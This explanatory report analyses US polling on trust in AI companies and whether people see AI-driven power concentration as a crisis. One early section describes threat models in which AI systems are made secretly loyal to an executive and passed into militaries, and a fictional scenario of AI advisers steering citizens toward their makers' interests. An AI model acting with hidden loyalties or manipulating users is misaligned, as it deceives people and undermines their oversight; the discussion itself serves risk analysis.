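# Public trust in AI companies, the news media, and whether people see AI-driven concentration of power as a crisis

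## What AI-driven power concentration means, and why public perception matters to it

AI-driven power concentration is a shift of economic or political power to a small group of people because they control advanced artificial intelligence. The group might be the leaders of one or more companies, a government, or a mixture of these. Researchers, regulators and campaigners disagree about how likely such a shift is, how far it could go and whether it has already begun. Polls in the United States find widespread distrust of the companies that build AI, but people can distrust a company without seeing its power as an emergency or voting as if it were one. The news media matter here because very few people see the inside of an AI company themselves.

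In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Much of what people complain about today falls short of this. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares are high, but they measure control over the supply of AI, and showing that this leads to political control over a majority would take further argument.

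### Three routes

The careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours published one such argument in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the profile in April 2025 and updated it that December. She argues that large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI systems could do the work instead, whoever controlled the best systems would no longer have to persuade those people that the project was a good idea, or at least tolerable. Hadshar describes three routes to extreme power concentration and expects them to reinforce each other.

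One route to concentrated power is to seize institutions. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, describes how this could happen. A head of state could push for military systems that obey him personally, above the law. A few executives or officials could keep the strongest capabilities in planning, weapons design and hacking to themselves. Or the head of an AI company could order the AI systems that had replaced his engineers to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty to the next, until a government bought the product and installed it in its army. Hadshar points out that a coup need not take a large force, since ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Secretly loyal systems might be detected, however. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, and 80,000 Hours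 grants that these are so far very basic and easy to find, but nobody knows whether that will last.

The economic route is slower. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to pay for human labour. If machines did that labour, most of the money would go to their owners, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that everyone else would find it increasingly hard to regain influence through hard work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this could affect government. Governments now depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the legal system. A government that drew its income from AI companies and automated those jobs would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content.

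Countries that might come to depend on AI revenue are usually compared with those that depend on oil. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies about 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway, and only Norway is a secure democracy. This might be because Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, or equally because 30% is too small a share to undermine democracy. Three examples are too few to tell which explanation is right, and we would expect very different outcomes under each for a country that came to depend on AI for most of its revenue.

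The third route is the erosion of people's ability to understand events and coordinate a response, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference. Some of it would be deliberate, as when a company hides what its systems can do or aims a persuasion campaign at individual legislators. It could also happen without anyone intending it, if events move too fast to follow or if the AI advisers people rely on favour the firms that built them. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three routes, and it is the most directly relevant to public opinion.

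A fictional scenario in the profile shows how this might look to people living through it. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do. Fear of China leads the US government to pool all American AI work under one council, where Apex holds three of nine seats. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models forecast economic collapse. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the deal, and the advisers, which mostly run on the two merging firms' models, give persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest. By 2035 the two firms' systems filter all the major channels of information, and everything people read or hear reassures them. The scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen, but it shows how this route differs from a coup or an economic takeover. An alert public might resist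 those, whereas here people lose the alertness they would need to resist.

### The public as a check

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people, states, businesses and AI, lists voting, protest, civil disobedience, juries that refuse to convict, and public opinion as ways people restrain a state. Strikes are another. Some of these work through formal rules, and others work because rulers need people. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and that this reliance spreads power through a society whether or not anyone designed it to. So public perception matters, because voters who see a threat can vote against it, and the people who would have to carry out an order can refuse.

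In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Hadshar argued that these checks could formally remain in place but lose their effect. In the scenario she imagines, the United States still holds elections and small groups inside the parties still choose the candidates, but they do so with AI systems from big technology companies, and only candidates acceptable to those companies get through. Nobody has a job, so elections are decided by who promises the most generous state payments. People grow richer and accept this, while a few others decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone reads. Strikes no longer work because people have no labour to withhold, and rebellion has no prospect of success once machines do the fighting.

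Qureshi objected that pensioners and the unemployed already vote, although they add little to state revenue, which suggests that democracies value people's say for non-economic reasons. Hadshar agreed that such reasons exist, but replied that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote might change quickly once AI produced much of what people read. Her point about how few people live in democracies does little to answer the objection for long-established ones. Her point about changing beliefs is a guess about persuasion, and she herself says that the information problem might turn out fine.

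Others doubt that the public is much of a check on this power now. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), a work of legal theory, contends that democratic states have never held economic power to account and that it is "simply delusional" to expect them to start with AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, agrees in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that AI already concentrates power in large technology firms. But it describes that power as "vastly inflated" and open to disruption, citing the US government's court victories over Google's monopolies and a turn in public opinion against the firms. On the institute's account, public opinion already constrains the companies.

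If Hadshar is right, the present matters more than the future, because people can only use their leverage while they have it. She thinks manual workers may even gain bargaining power for a while, as office work is automated before theirs, and that societies could use this time to strengthen their institutions. She also doubts that people will focus on the concentration of power. War, unemployment and rights for AI systems could all seem more pressing, and outsiders may struggle to distinguish ordinary collusion among business elites from something that will permanently end their own influence. She thinks the general public may be a less important check than some narrower groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, and asks where those groups will get their information in ten or twenty years.

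### The case against alarm

Power may stay spread out without any special effort, and the profile itself lists ways this could happen. AI's useful capabilities might hit a ceiling, or the feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems might prove weak, so that no developer pulls far ahead. Regulators might redistribute the gains. Most powerful people would stand to lose power, and they would fight to keep it. Hadshar's case is also a forecast about systems that don't yet exist. She told Qureshi that if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time, she would expect power to concentrate about as much as it has in the past and wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration.

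Competition is another reason for calm, up to a point. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, concedes that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, that customers switch between them fairly easily, and that the firms compete fiercely. But he worries about agents, the programs that send emails, make bookings and buy things on a person's behalf. An agent that knows someone's preferences and can access their bank account is much harder to leave than a chatbot, and Google, Meta and Microsoft already bundle their agents with Android, WhatsApp and Office.

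In a July 2026 speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that AI might help workers on lower and middle incomes the most (Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?*). He also warned in November that a few dominant AI companies could take a disproportionate share of the gains, according to The Tribune's *AI's biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*.

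The claim that AI will concentrate power is also different from the claim that it will cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone arguing from the first to the second has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Wide access to powerful AI is hard to monitor and has dangers of its own. 80,000 Hours accepts that a developer without rivals would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety.

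Public alarm can also do harm. Governments tend to expand their powers in emergencies, and *The Digital Gorilla* warns that AI systems a state deploys for a crisis can stay in use after it ends and come to look like routine administration. Closer oversight of AI companies might stop an executive from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so. If everyone believes that others are about to seize power, some will try to do it first. In the Apex story, the council was created because of a scare about China. A public that doesn't see a crisis may be overlooking a danger, or it may be judging the odds sensibly.

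### Distrust, concern, salience and crisis

Trusting a company means being willing to rely on it because one thinks it is competent, honest and well-intentioned. People can believe one of these things without believing the others. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing court cases may doubt its maker's competence but not its motives. Someone else may think the company has brilliant engineers and makes accurate public statements but doesn't care what happens to her. Both will tell a pollster that they distrust AI companies, so a single question about trust can't distinguish them. But only the second has much reason to fear the companies' power, since a company that can't build a reliable product is unlikely to gain much of it.

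Concern about AI is directed at the technology and its effects, such as lost jobs, faked videos or weapons, so a person can be concerned and still think well of a particular firm. Salience is how much weight a person gives an issue relative to others. Many people have firm views of AI companies when asked but otherwise go months without thinking about them, because rent and medical bills come first. A sense of crisis also requires believing that a serious threat exists and needs action now. It needn't involve distrust. An American who feared that China was about to win a race in AI might feel a strong sense of crisis, trust the American companies, and want the government to give them more power.

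### Reading a poll

Pollsters interview a sample, so their results vary by chance. The usual margin of error, at 95% confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the sample size. If 50% of 1,000 randomly chosen adults say they distrust AI companies, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 47% and 53%. The margin doubles for a subgroup of 250 people. For the change between two polls of 1,000 people, it is about 4.4 points, so a three-point rise in distrust may be due to chance. The formula also leaves out errors that a bigger sample won't fix, above all the possibility that people who answer surveys differ from those who don't.

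The wording of a survey question can affect the results far more than chance does. The 80,000 Hours profile cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every human *task* by 2047. When asked instead about all human *occupations*, researchers in the same survey put the date at 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Wording probably has an even larger effect on members of the public, who have thought less about the subject than experts. Respondents asked "Are you worried that AI companies have too much power?" only have to agree, whereas those asked "What is the most important problem facing the country?" have to think of AI themselves. The first question measures concern and the second measures salience, so a large majority could say they are worried about AI companies' power while very few name AI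 as the country's most important problem.

### From event to response

Several steps separate a shift of power from any public response to it. Journalists have to cover the shift, and they choose which side of it to stress. People then have to notice it and form an opinion, and that opinion has to reach politicians, regulators or companies, who may act on it. The process can fail at any step, and some events are more likely to get through it than others. Von Thun observes that in 2026 several widely publicised hacks by AI agents raised alarm about cybersecurity, but he considers corporate control of the agents an equally dangerous threat. A hack is easier to report because it has a victim and a date. When a company adds an agent to a phone that people already own, it looks like a software update, and an editor could reasonably decide that it isn't news.

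## What surveys find about trust in AI companies and their power

American pollsters often ask about AI, but mostly about jobs, regulation and whether the technology does more harm than good. Only a few have asked about the power of the companies that build it. The answers lean heavily one way, although none of these pollsters defined power as strictly as Stead and Hobbs did.

### Questions about power

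In May 2026 CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether "AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to" do each of four things. A majority said yes to each: 78% to "give themselves more power", 78% to replacing human workers, 71% to making scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making people's tasks easier. People could say yes to all four, so at least 49% must believe that the companies want both power and scientific and medical advances.

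This is the clearest result on the subject, but it is about companies' motives. Someone can think a company wants power without thinking it will get any, or without minding much if it does. "Power" might also mean market share to one person and control of the government to another. Respondents had to choose yes or no, and almost none skipped the question, so the 78% probably includes people who had never thought about it.

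A month later Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future, and 52% chose Big Tech while 47% chose big government (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 2026). In 2019 only 35% chose tech companies and 58% chose the government. Big Tech's five-point lead in 2026 could be chance. The margin of error is three points for each share and about six for the gap between them, because a voter who switches sides changes both shares. But the gap has moved 28 points toward Big Tech since 2019, which is far too much for chance. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House can't explain it either.

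The Fox question also has a weakness because it makes people compare Big Tech with the government. Some voters may have chosen Big Tech because they had come to fear the government less. The phrase "Big Tech" also covers social media, search and online shopping, so AI may account for only part of the change. Chris Anderson, a Democrat who runs the poll with a Republican, thinks voters are asking whether rapid growth has concentrated too much power in institutions outside public control. The results fit his explanation, but seven more years of irritation with social media could also explain them.

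Two other polls had sponsors with a stake in the answer. The Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 smaller technology companies and wants checks on their larger rivals, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,275 adults in July 2026. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports that 71% said Big Tech companies and their chief executives had too much power, while 2% said they had too little. In the same survey, 68% supported using existing antitrust law against tech companies and 3% opposed it. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, had Morning Consult poll registered voters. Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) reported in January that most of these voters said tech companies had too much influence in Washington, and 49% thought Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies.

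Sponsors choose the questions and can keep disappointing results to themselves, so we should discount these two polls somewhat. I wouldn't be the only reader to notice, though, that the

The Little Tech Association's 71% is lower than the 78% found by CBS News, which asked a different question and had no similar sponsor.

In July 2025 Scott Rasmussen surveyed 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2025), and 59% said that AI gives more power to the tech companies that create it than to the people who use it.

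That makes five national polls in about a year. There may be a few others, but questions like these are rare. None of the five pollsters asked about the dangers that worry researchers most, such as a coup or the loss of ordinary people's political influence, so we don't know whether the 78% had either in mind.

The nearest substitute is an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which asked about a range of risks. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 54% saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Both risks are related to concentrated power but distinct from it. More people (73%) saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and fewer (33%) saw a high risk of human extinction.

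Company power also rarely comes up when people describe AI in their own words. The voters in the June poll most often called AI helpful or innovative, or a bad idea (14% each). Some mentioned jobs (5%) or the potential for abuse (3%), but none of the categories Fox News lists is about the companies' power. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) collected spoken answers from 1,087 adults in March and April about how they felt about AI. The largest group was concerned but had mixed feelings, and its most common worries were a lack of regulation, lost jobs and the erosion of truth. So people readily agree that the companies want power when a pollster suggests it, but few seem to raise it themselves.

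### Trust in the companies

Every spring since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans a question that Bentley words as "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In 2023, 21% answered "a lot" or "some". In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 77% answered "not much" or "not at all", so about 23% answered "a lot" or "some". That share rose to 31% in a May 2025 survey of 3,007 adults, though only 3% of all respondents said "a lot" (Gallup, 2025).

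Trust fell four points to 27% in May 2026, in a survey of 3,270 adults reported by Gallup (2026). With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce such a fall. Trust was low when the series began, and it is still a little higher than it was then.

"Businesses" is also a very broad word. It includes a supermarket that uses AI to plan shifts and a bank that uses it to screen loans, as well as OpenAI and Google. Pew Research Center came closer to measuring trust in AI developers. In figures it published in April 2025, 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter regulation, cites the finding in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*. The document gathers polls that support the group's case, but Pew conducted this one.

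Questions about named executives produce even more distrust, at least among the young. In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab surveyed Americans aged 18 to 34. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reported that about three quarters did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. It is odd that Amodei was the least trusted, since he is known for urging caution. Many respondents may not have known who he was, and so had little reason to say they trusted him.

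### How the wording changes the answer

Much of the disagreement between polls on trust comes from what people had to judge and which answers they could give. Two surveys about the accuracy of AI show the effect of the answer options. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trusted the information AI provides, and half said "a lot" or "some". Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults in March 2026 how much of the time they could trust AI-generated information, and only 21% said "most" or "almost all" of the time.

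Trust probably didn't halve in four months, since the two pollsters classified moderate answers differently. In the NORC survey 45% chose "some trust", which NORC counted as trusting. In the Quinnipiac survey 49% chose "only some of the time", which Quinnipiac counted as sceptical. These two groups likely hold much the same moderate views, so a headline about whether most Americans trust AI can depend on how the pollster treats the middle answer.

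Trust also depends on what people are asked to judge. When YouGov (2026) asked about AI in general in February, 35% trusted it a fair amount or more. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about specific abilities, and 32% trusted AI to make unbiased decisions, while 23% trusted it to make ethical ones.

| What people judged | Pollster and date | Share who gave a trusting answer |
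|---|---|---|
| Information from AI | NORC, November 2025 | 50% |
| Information from AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 21% |
| AI in general | YouGov, February 2026 | 35% |
| AI's ability to make ethical decisions | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 23% |
| Businesses that use AI | Gallup, May 2026 | 27% |
| Big Tech's management of AI | Little Tech Association and YouGov, July 2026 | Under 20% |
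| Government policy to ensure appropriate use | CBS News, May 2026 | 32% |

We can't rank these rows precisely, because the pollsters offered different answers and used different samples. But in every row except NORC's, only a minority of respondents express trust, and the companies are trusted no more than the technology. Big Tech has the lowest figure, though that figure comes from a poll that Big Tech's smaller rivals paid for.

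### Who should restrain them

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% said it wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February and March 2026 and found that 65% held this view (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Annenberg let people say that the government had done "about the right amount", which 26% chose, while Quinnipiac offered only enough or not enough. That may account for most of the difference.

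In the Annenberg survey, 43% of respondents who expected AI to have a "very positive" effect on the country still said the government had done too little, so this view is not limited to people who dislike AI. Only 8% of all respondents said the government had done too much.

Another poll, published by the Associated Press and NORC in October 2026, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said this about protecting workers. Only about half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Politicians who argue that the United States must move fast to beat China are therefore appealing to a goal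 that Americans as a whole rate below keeping AI under human control.

Most people who want regulation doubt they will get it. In the May poll, 67% of respondents said government policy probably or certainly would not "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways". *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports that these doubters were also especially likely to expect job losses. In early 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023.

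Neither party has a decisive advantage on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would. The Associated Press and NORC let people reject both parties, and about four in ten did. In the Little Tech Association's poll, nearly half of respondents trusted none of the listed institutions to manage AI, which included small businesses, state and local officials, Congress and the Trump administration.

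The public's ability to act as a check on AI companies may depend on whether people trust the government. Voters who distrust the companies but trust the government can support giving it new powers over them, while those who distrust both may want rules but not trust anyone to write them. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to a rapid one aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, but that they agreed very little on who should regulate AI.

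Campaign groups have published stronger-sounding results. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of advanced AI, commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. In the figures Public Citizen quotes, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. The 64% matches the share who told the Associated Press that AI was moving too fast, but supporting a pause is a much stronger position. Specifying that the pause would last until AI is proven safe probably raised support, since few people will say they want to continue with something that hasn't been shown to be safe.

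A sponsor with different interests, the Special Competitive Studies Project, got similar answers in a survey with Gallup published in September 2025. The think tank focuses on American competitiveness. In the survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to some kind of rules, but agreement with such a general statement doesn't show whether people want light rules or heavy ones.

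### Party, age and use

The parties differ less over the companies' motives than over what the government should do. In the CBS News poll, 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Republicans also have more confidence in the present government, with 52% expecting its policy to ensure appropriate use of AI, compared with 20% of Democrats. These figures might well reverse under a Democratic president.

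The Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That gap of 65 points was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. More people also thought the two would have done about the same on AI than on any other issue. Opinion on AI is less partisan than opinion on other issues, partly because many people don't yet know the parties' positions.

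Young adults have become more distrustful of how businesses use AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Yet people under 30 were the least likely age group to tell CBS News that AI companies wanted more power (71%, compared with 81% of those aged 45 to 64).

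The Fox poll from June found that voters under 30 had become much more positive about AI since 2023, but in Gallup's series the share of young adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% to 47% over the same period. Gallup's result deserves more weight because it used a fixed question and a sample three times as large. Fox sorted voters' own descriptions into categories and must have had only a modest number of young respondents.

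Older people may look more trusting than they are, because many have no opinion. Quinnipiac University asked whether "AI development is being led by people or organizations that represent your interests". Only 19% of those born between 1928 and 1945 said no, compared with 56% of Millennials. But 76% of the older group said they didn't know enough about it, compared with 37% of Millennials, and only 2% said yes, a smaller share than in any younger generation.

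People who use AI trust its information far more than people who don't. In NORC's survey, 80% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. Using AI may build trust, but distrust may also keep people from using it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

Liking the product does not seem to make people trust the company. In the Little Tech Association's poll, 72% had used AI in the past three months and more than three in five of those had a positive experience, but fewer than one in five of all respondents trusted Big Tech to manage AI. Many people also think AI is better for them than for society. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% considered AI bad for society, but 50% considered it good for them personally. In the Pew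 Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, 42% said they used chatbots to search for information, while majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk.

### Does distrust come from ignorance?

At the start of the Bentley-Gallup series, *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023) suggested that a "knowledge deficit" about AI might explain why people didn't trust businesses to use it responsibly. If that is right, people who know more about AI should trust businesses more.

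There is some evidence that people with more education or knowledge of AI trust its answers more, but the link is much weaker for trust in companies. In the NORC survey, 61% of graduates had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 41% of people with a high school education or less. In 2024, Gallup found that nearly seven in ten people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI had little or no trust in businesses to use it responsibly, compared with 77% of all adults.

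Quinnipiac University's question about who leads AI development separates distrust from not knowing, and it shows that people who feel informed about AI are much more likely to hold a negative view. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said its leaders did not represent their interests and 27% said they didn't know enough to judge. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, 29% said the leaders did not represent them and 69% said they didn't know enough.

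The knowledge-deficit argument has some support even here, since the share who felt represented also rose with knowledge, from 1% to 9%. Among those who knew enough to answer, about 3% of the least knowledgeable and 12% of the most knowledgeable felt represented. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones by at least seven to one at every level of knowledge, so teaching people about AI seems unlikely to make many of them feel represented.

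All these people rated their own knowledge, which is a poor measure. 22% of Gen Z claimed to know a great deal about AI, compared with 6% of baby boomers, so some of the apparent effect of knowledge may really be an effect of age. Pew's comparison with experts avoids this problem. In its April 2025 figures, 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, only four points fewer than the public. For me to call the public's

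 distrust ignorant would mean saying the same of most of those experts.

### Other explanations

The reasons people give have more to do with whose interests the companies serve. Besides thinking that AI companies want power, 78% of Americans think they want to replace human workers. In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% the year before. The increase was larger among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%, and their trust in businesses fell by a third in the same year. Marco Marabelli, a professor at Bentley University, thinks young people fear that their future depends on how far companies replace humans with AI, and that they care more than older people about the environmental impact of data centres. The timing fits his explanation about jobs but doesn't prove it.

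Secrecy is another likely cause. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of Americans said businesses weren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. When Gallup asked in 2024 what businesses could do to reduce people's concerns, 57% chose transparency about how they use AI, and no other option got more than 34%. People may choose transparency partly because it sounds good and requires no sacrifice from them. They would not necessarily trust the companies more after seeing what they disclosed.

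Some of the distrust of AI companies reflects distrust of business in general. Only 41% of Americans trust businesses to act in society's best interest, according to Gallup, and about eight in ten think businesses have raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits. But even fewer, 27%, trust businesses with AI, so AI seems to add to the distrust.

A commentary in IPS Journal argues that trust in a technology depends mainly on trust in the institutions that develop and regulate it. Most people can't evaluate a vaccine trial or a safety claim about a language model, so they judge whether the people in charge are honest and competent. The share of Americans who considered vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024, and the commentary attributes this less to new evidence than to declining trust in drug companies and regulators. The share of people who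 believed genetically modified food is safe fell to 27% by 2020, although about 88% of the scientists in one survey considered it safe.

These cases support the claim that knowledge isn't enough. But the public disagreed with most scientists about genetically modified food, whereas it largely agrees with Pew's experts about AI companies. A company that compares its critics to people who refuse vaccines is therefore assuming that the expert consensus is in its favour, and Pew's survey of experts doesn't show that.

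### Outside the United States

People in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden are far more excited about AI than Americans are, according to the same IPS Journal commentary, which links this to confidence in government. In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international survey, at least half of respondents in each of those countries trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States. The link is plausible, but these countries differ from the United States in many other ways, including how much their people expect to gain from economic growth.

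A survey experiment gives firmer evidence on what people want done. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Each proposal prioritized either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. This is better than asking about safety alone, because people have to give something up to get it.

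The widest margin was for safety over innovation. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. Respondents in China also favored safety, but the difference there could have been due to chance.

Across the seven countries, people preferred government authority over AI to self-regulation by technology firms, but only by about three points. People in China, Germany, the UK and the United States accounted for that difference. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred to leave regulation to the firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to companies where they think the state is less able to govern a complex technology. People favoured government authority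 over AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace.

Germans, Britons, Indians, Brazilians and South Africans preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. In the two countries whose companies lead in AI, the Chinese preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

The experiment also found high support for regulating AI in all seven countries. Support was higher among people who thought AI risky and among those who knew more about it, but trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology made no significant difference. With more than 14,000 respondents, a strong link would probably have shown up. People who trust the companies seem to want regulation about as much as people who don't, so the public might still want a company regulated even if it trusted that company.

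## Why concern may not become a sense of crisis

Nearly eight in ten registered voters said in May 2026 that it was extremely urgent (40%) or very urgent (37%) for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). These answers may not reflect a sense of crisis, because the pollsters raised the subject and a voter could call AI regulation urgent without putting it above any other issue.

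AI looks much less pressing when people compare it with other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the November midterms, placing it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84% and the future of democracy second with 73%. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* reports that about four in ten voters in a pre-election Associated Press and NORC survey wanted the next Congress to make new laws regulating AI a high priority. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living, and seven in ten of ending the war with Iran.

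Eleventh place is still respectable for such a new issue. AI was within two points of gun policy and abortion, which American parties and campaign groups have fought over for decades. More Democratic voters (54%) than Republican voters (34%) called AI very important.

### What people name without a prompt

All of these questions mention AI. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting AI or any other answer. Most people name only one or two problems, so the results show little beyond their main worry.

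Gallup's question is also an imprecise measure of worry about the power of AI companies. Gallup sorts the answers into categories, which over the years have included technology, corporate corruption and the gap between rich and poor. If someone answered that a few tech billionaires run everything, Gallup might put that answer in any of the three.

The balance of power between AI companies and everyone else is a remote problem next to a family's medical bills. In December 2025, the Associated Press and NORC let adults name up to five issues they wanted the government to work on in 2026, which left room for lesser worries. About four in ten named health care and about a third named the cost of living, with immigration another leading concern, according to AP's *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025). Julia Dvorak of Iowa told AP she feared that her 83-year-old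 mother's emergency room visits would use up her mother's retirement savings and force her onto Medicaid.

Few people raised the companies' power in the spoken answers that Slingshot Strategies collected that spring, even though they could talk freely. When Slingshot named six companies and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart (*Americans on AI, in their own words*, 2026). Those who had opinions talked about ethics, privacy, surveillance and whether the companies put profit before the public good.

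One question came close to asking about power. Slingshot told people that Elon Musk owned xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and asked what they thought of that. People could have objected to one very rich man controlling an AI system, but their answers depended mostly on how they already felt about Musk. This suggests that many were judging Musk himself, and that those who disliked him might have accepted a different billionaire as the owner.

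Concentrated power isn't among the leading answers in any of these polls. People may still care about it, because few would use such an abstract phrase in conversation, and a complaint about profit or surveillance may come from the same worry. But someone who thought a handful of companies were about to take over the country would probably mention it when a pollster asked how they felt about AI.

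### The 2026 exit polls

In NBC's exit poll for the midterms of 3 November 2026, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Far more voters cited the leading issues. About nine in ten called corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026).

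CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. This matches NBC's figure and confirms that it was reported correctly, but the two figures probably come from the same poll. In 2025, the research firm SSRS ran one poll for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC (CBS News, 2025), and the networks appear to have kept that arrangement. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) also draws on a "Voter Poll", with nearly 80,000 respondents.

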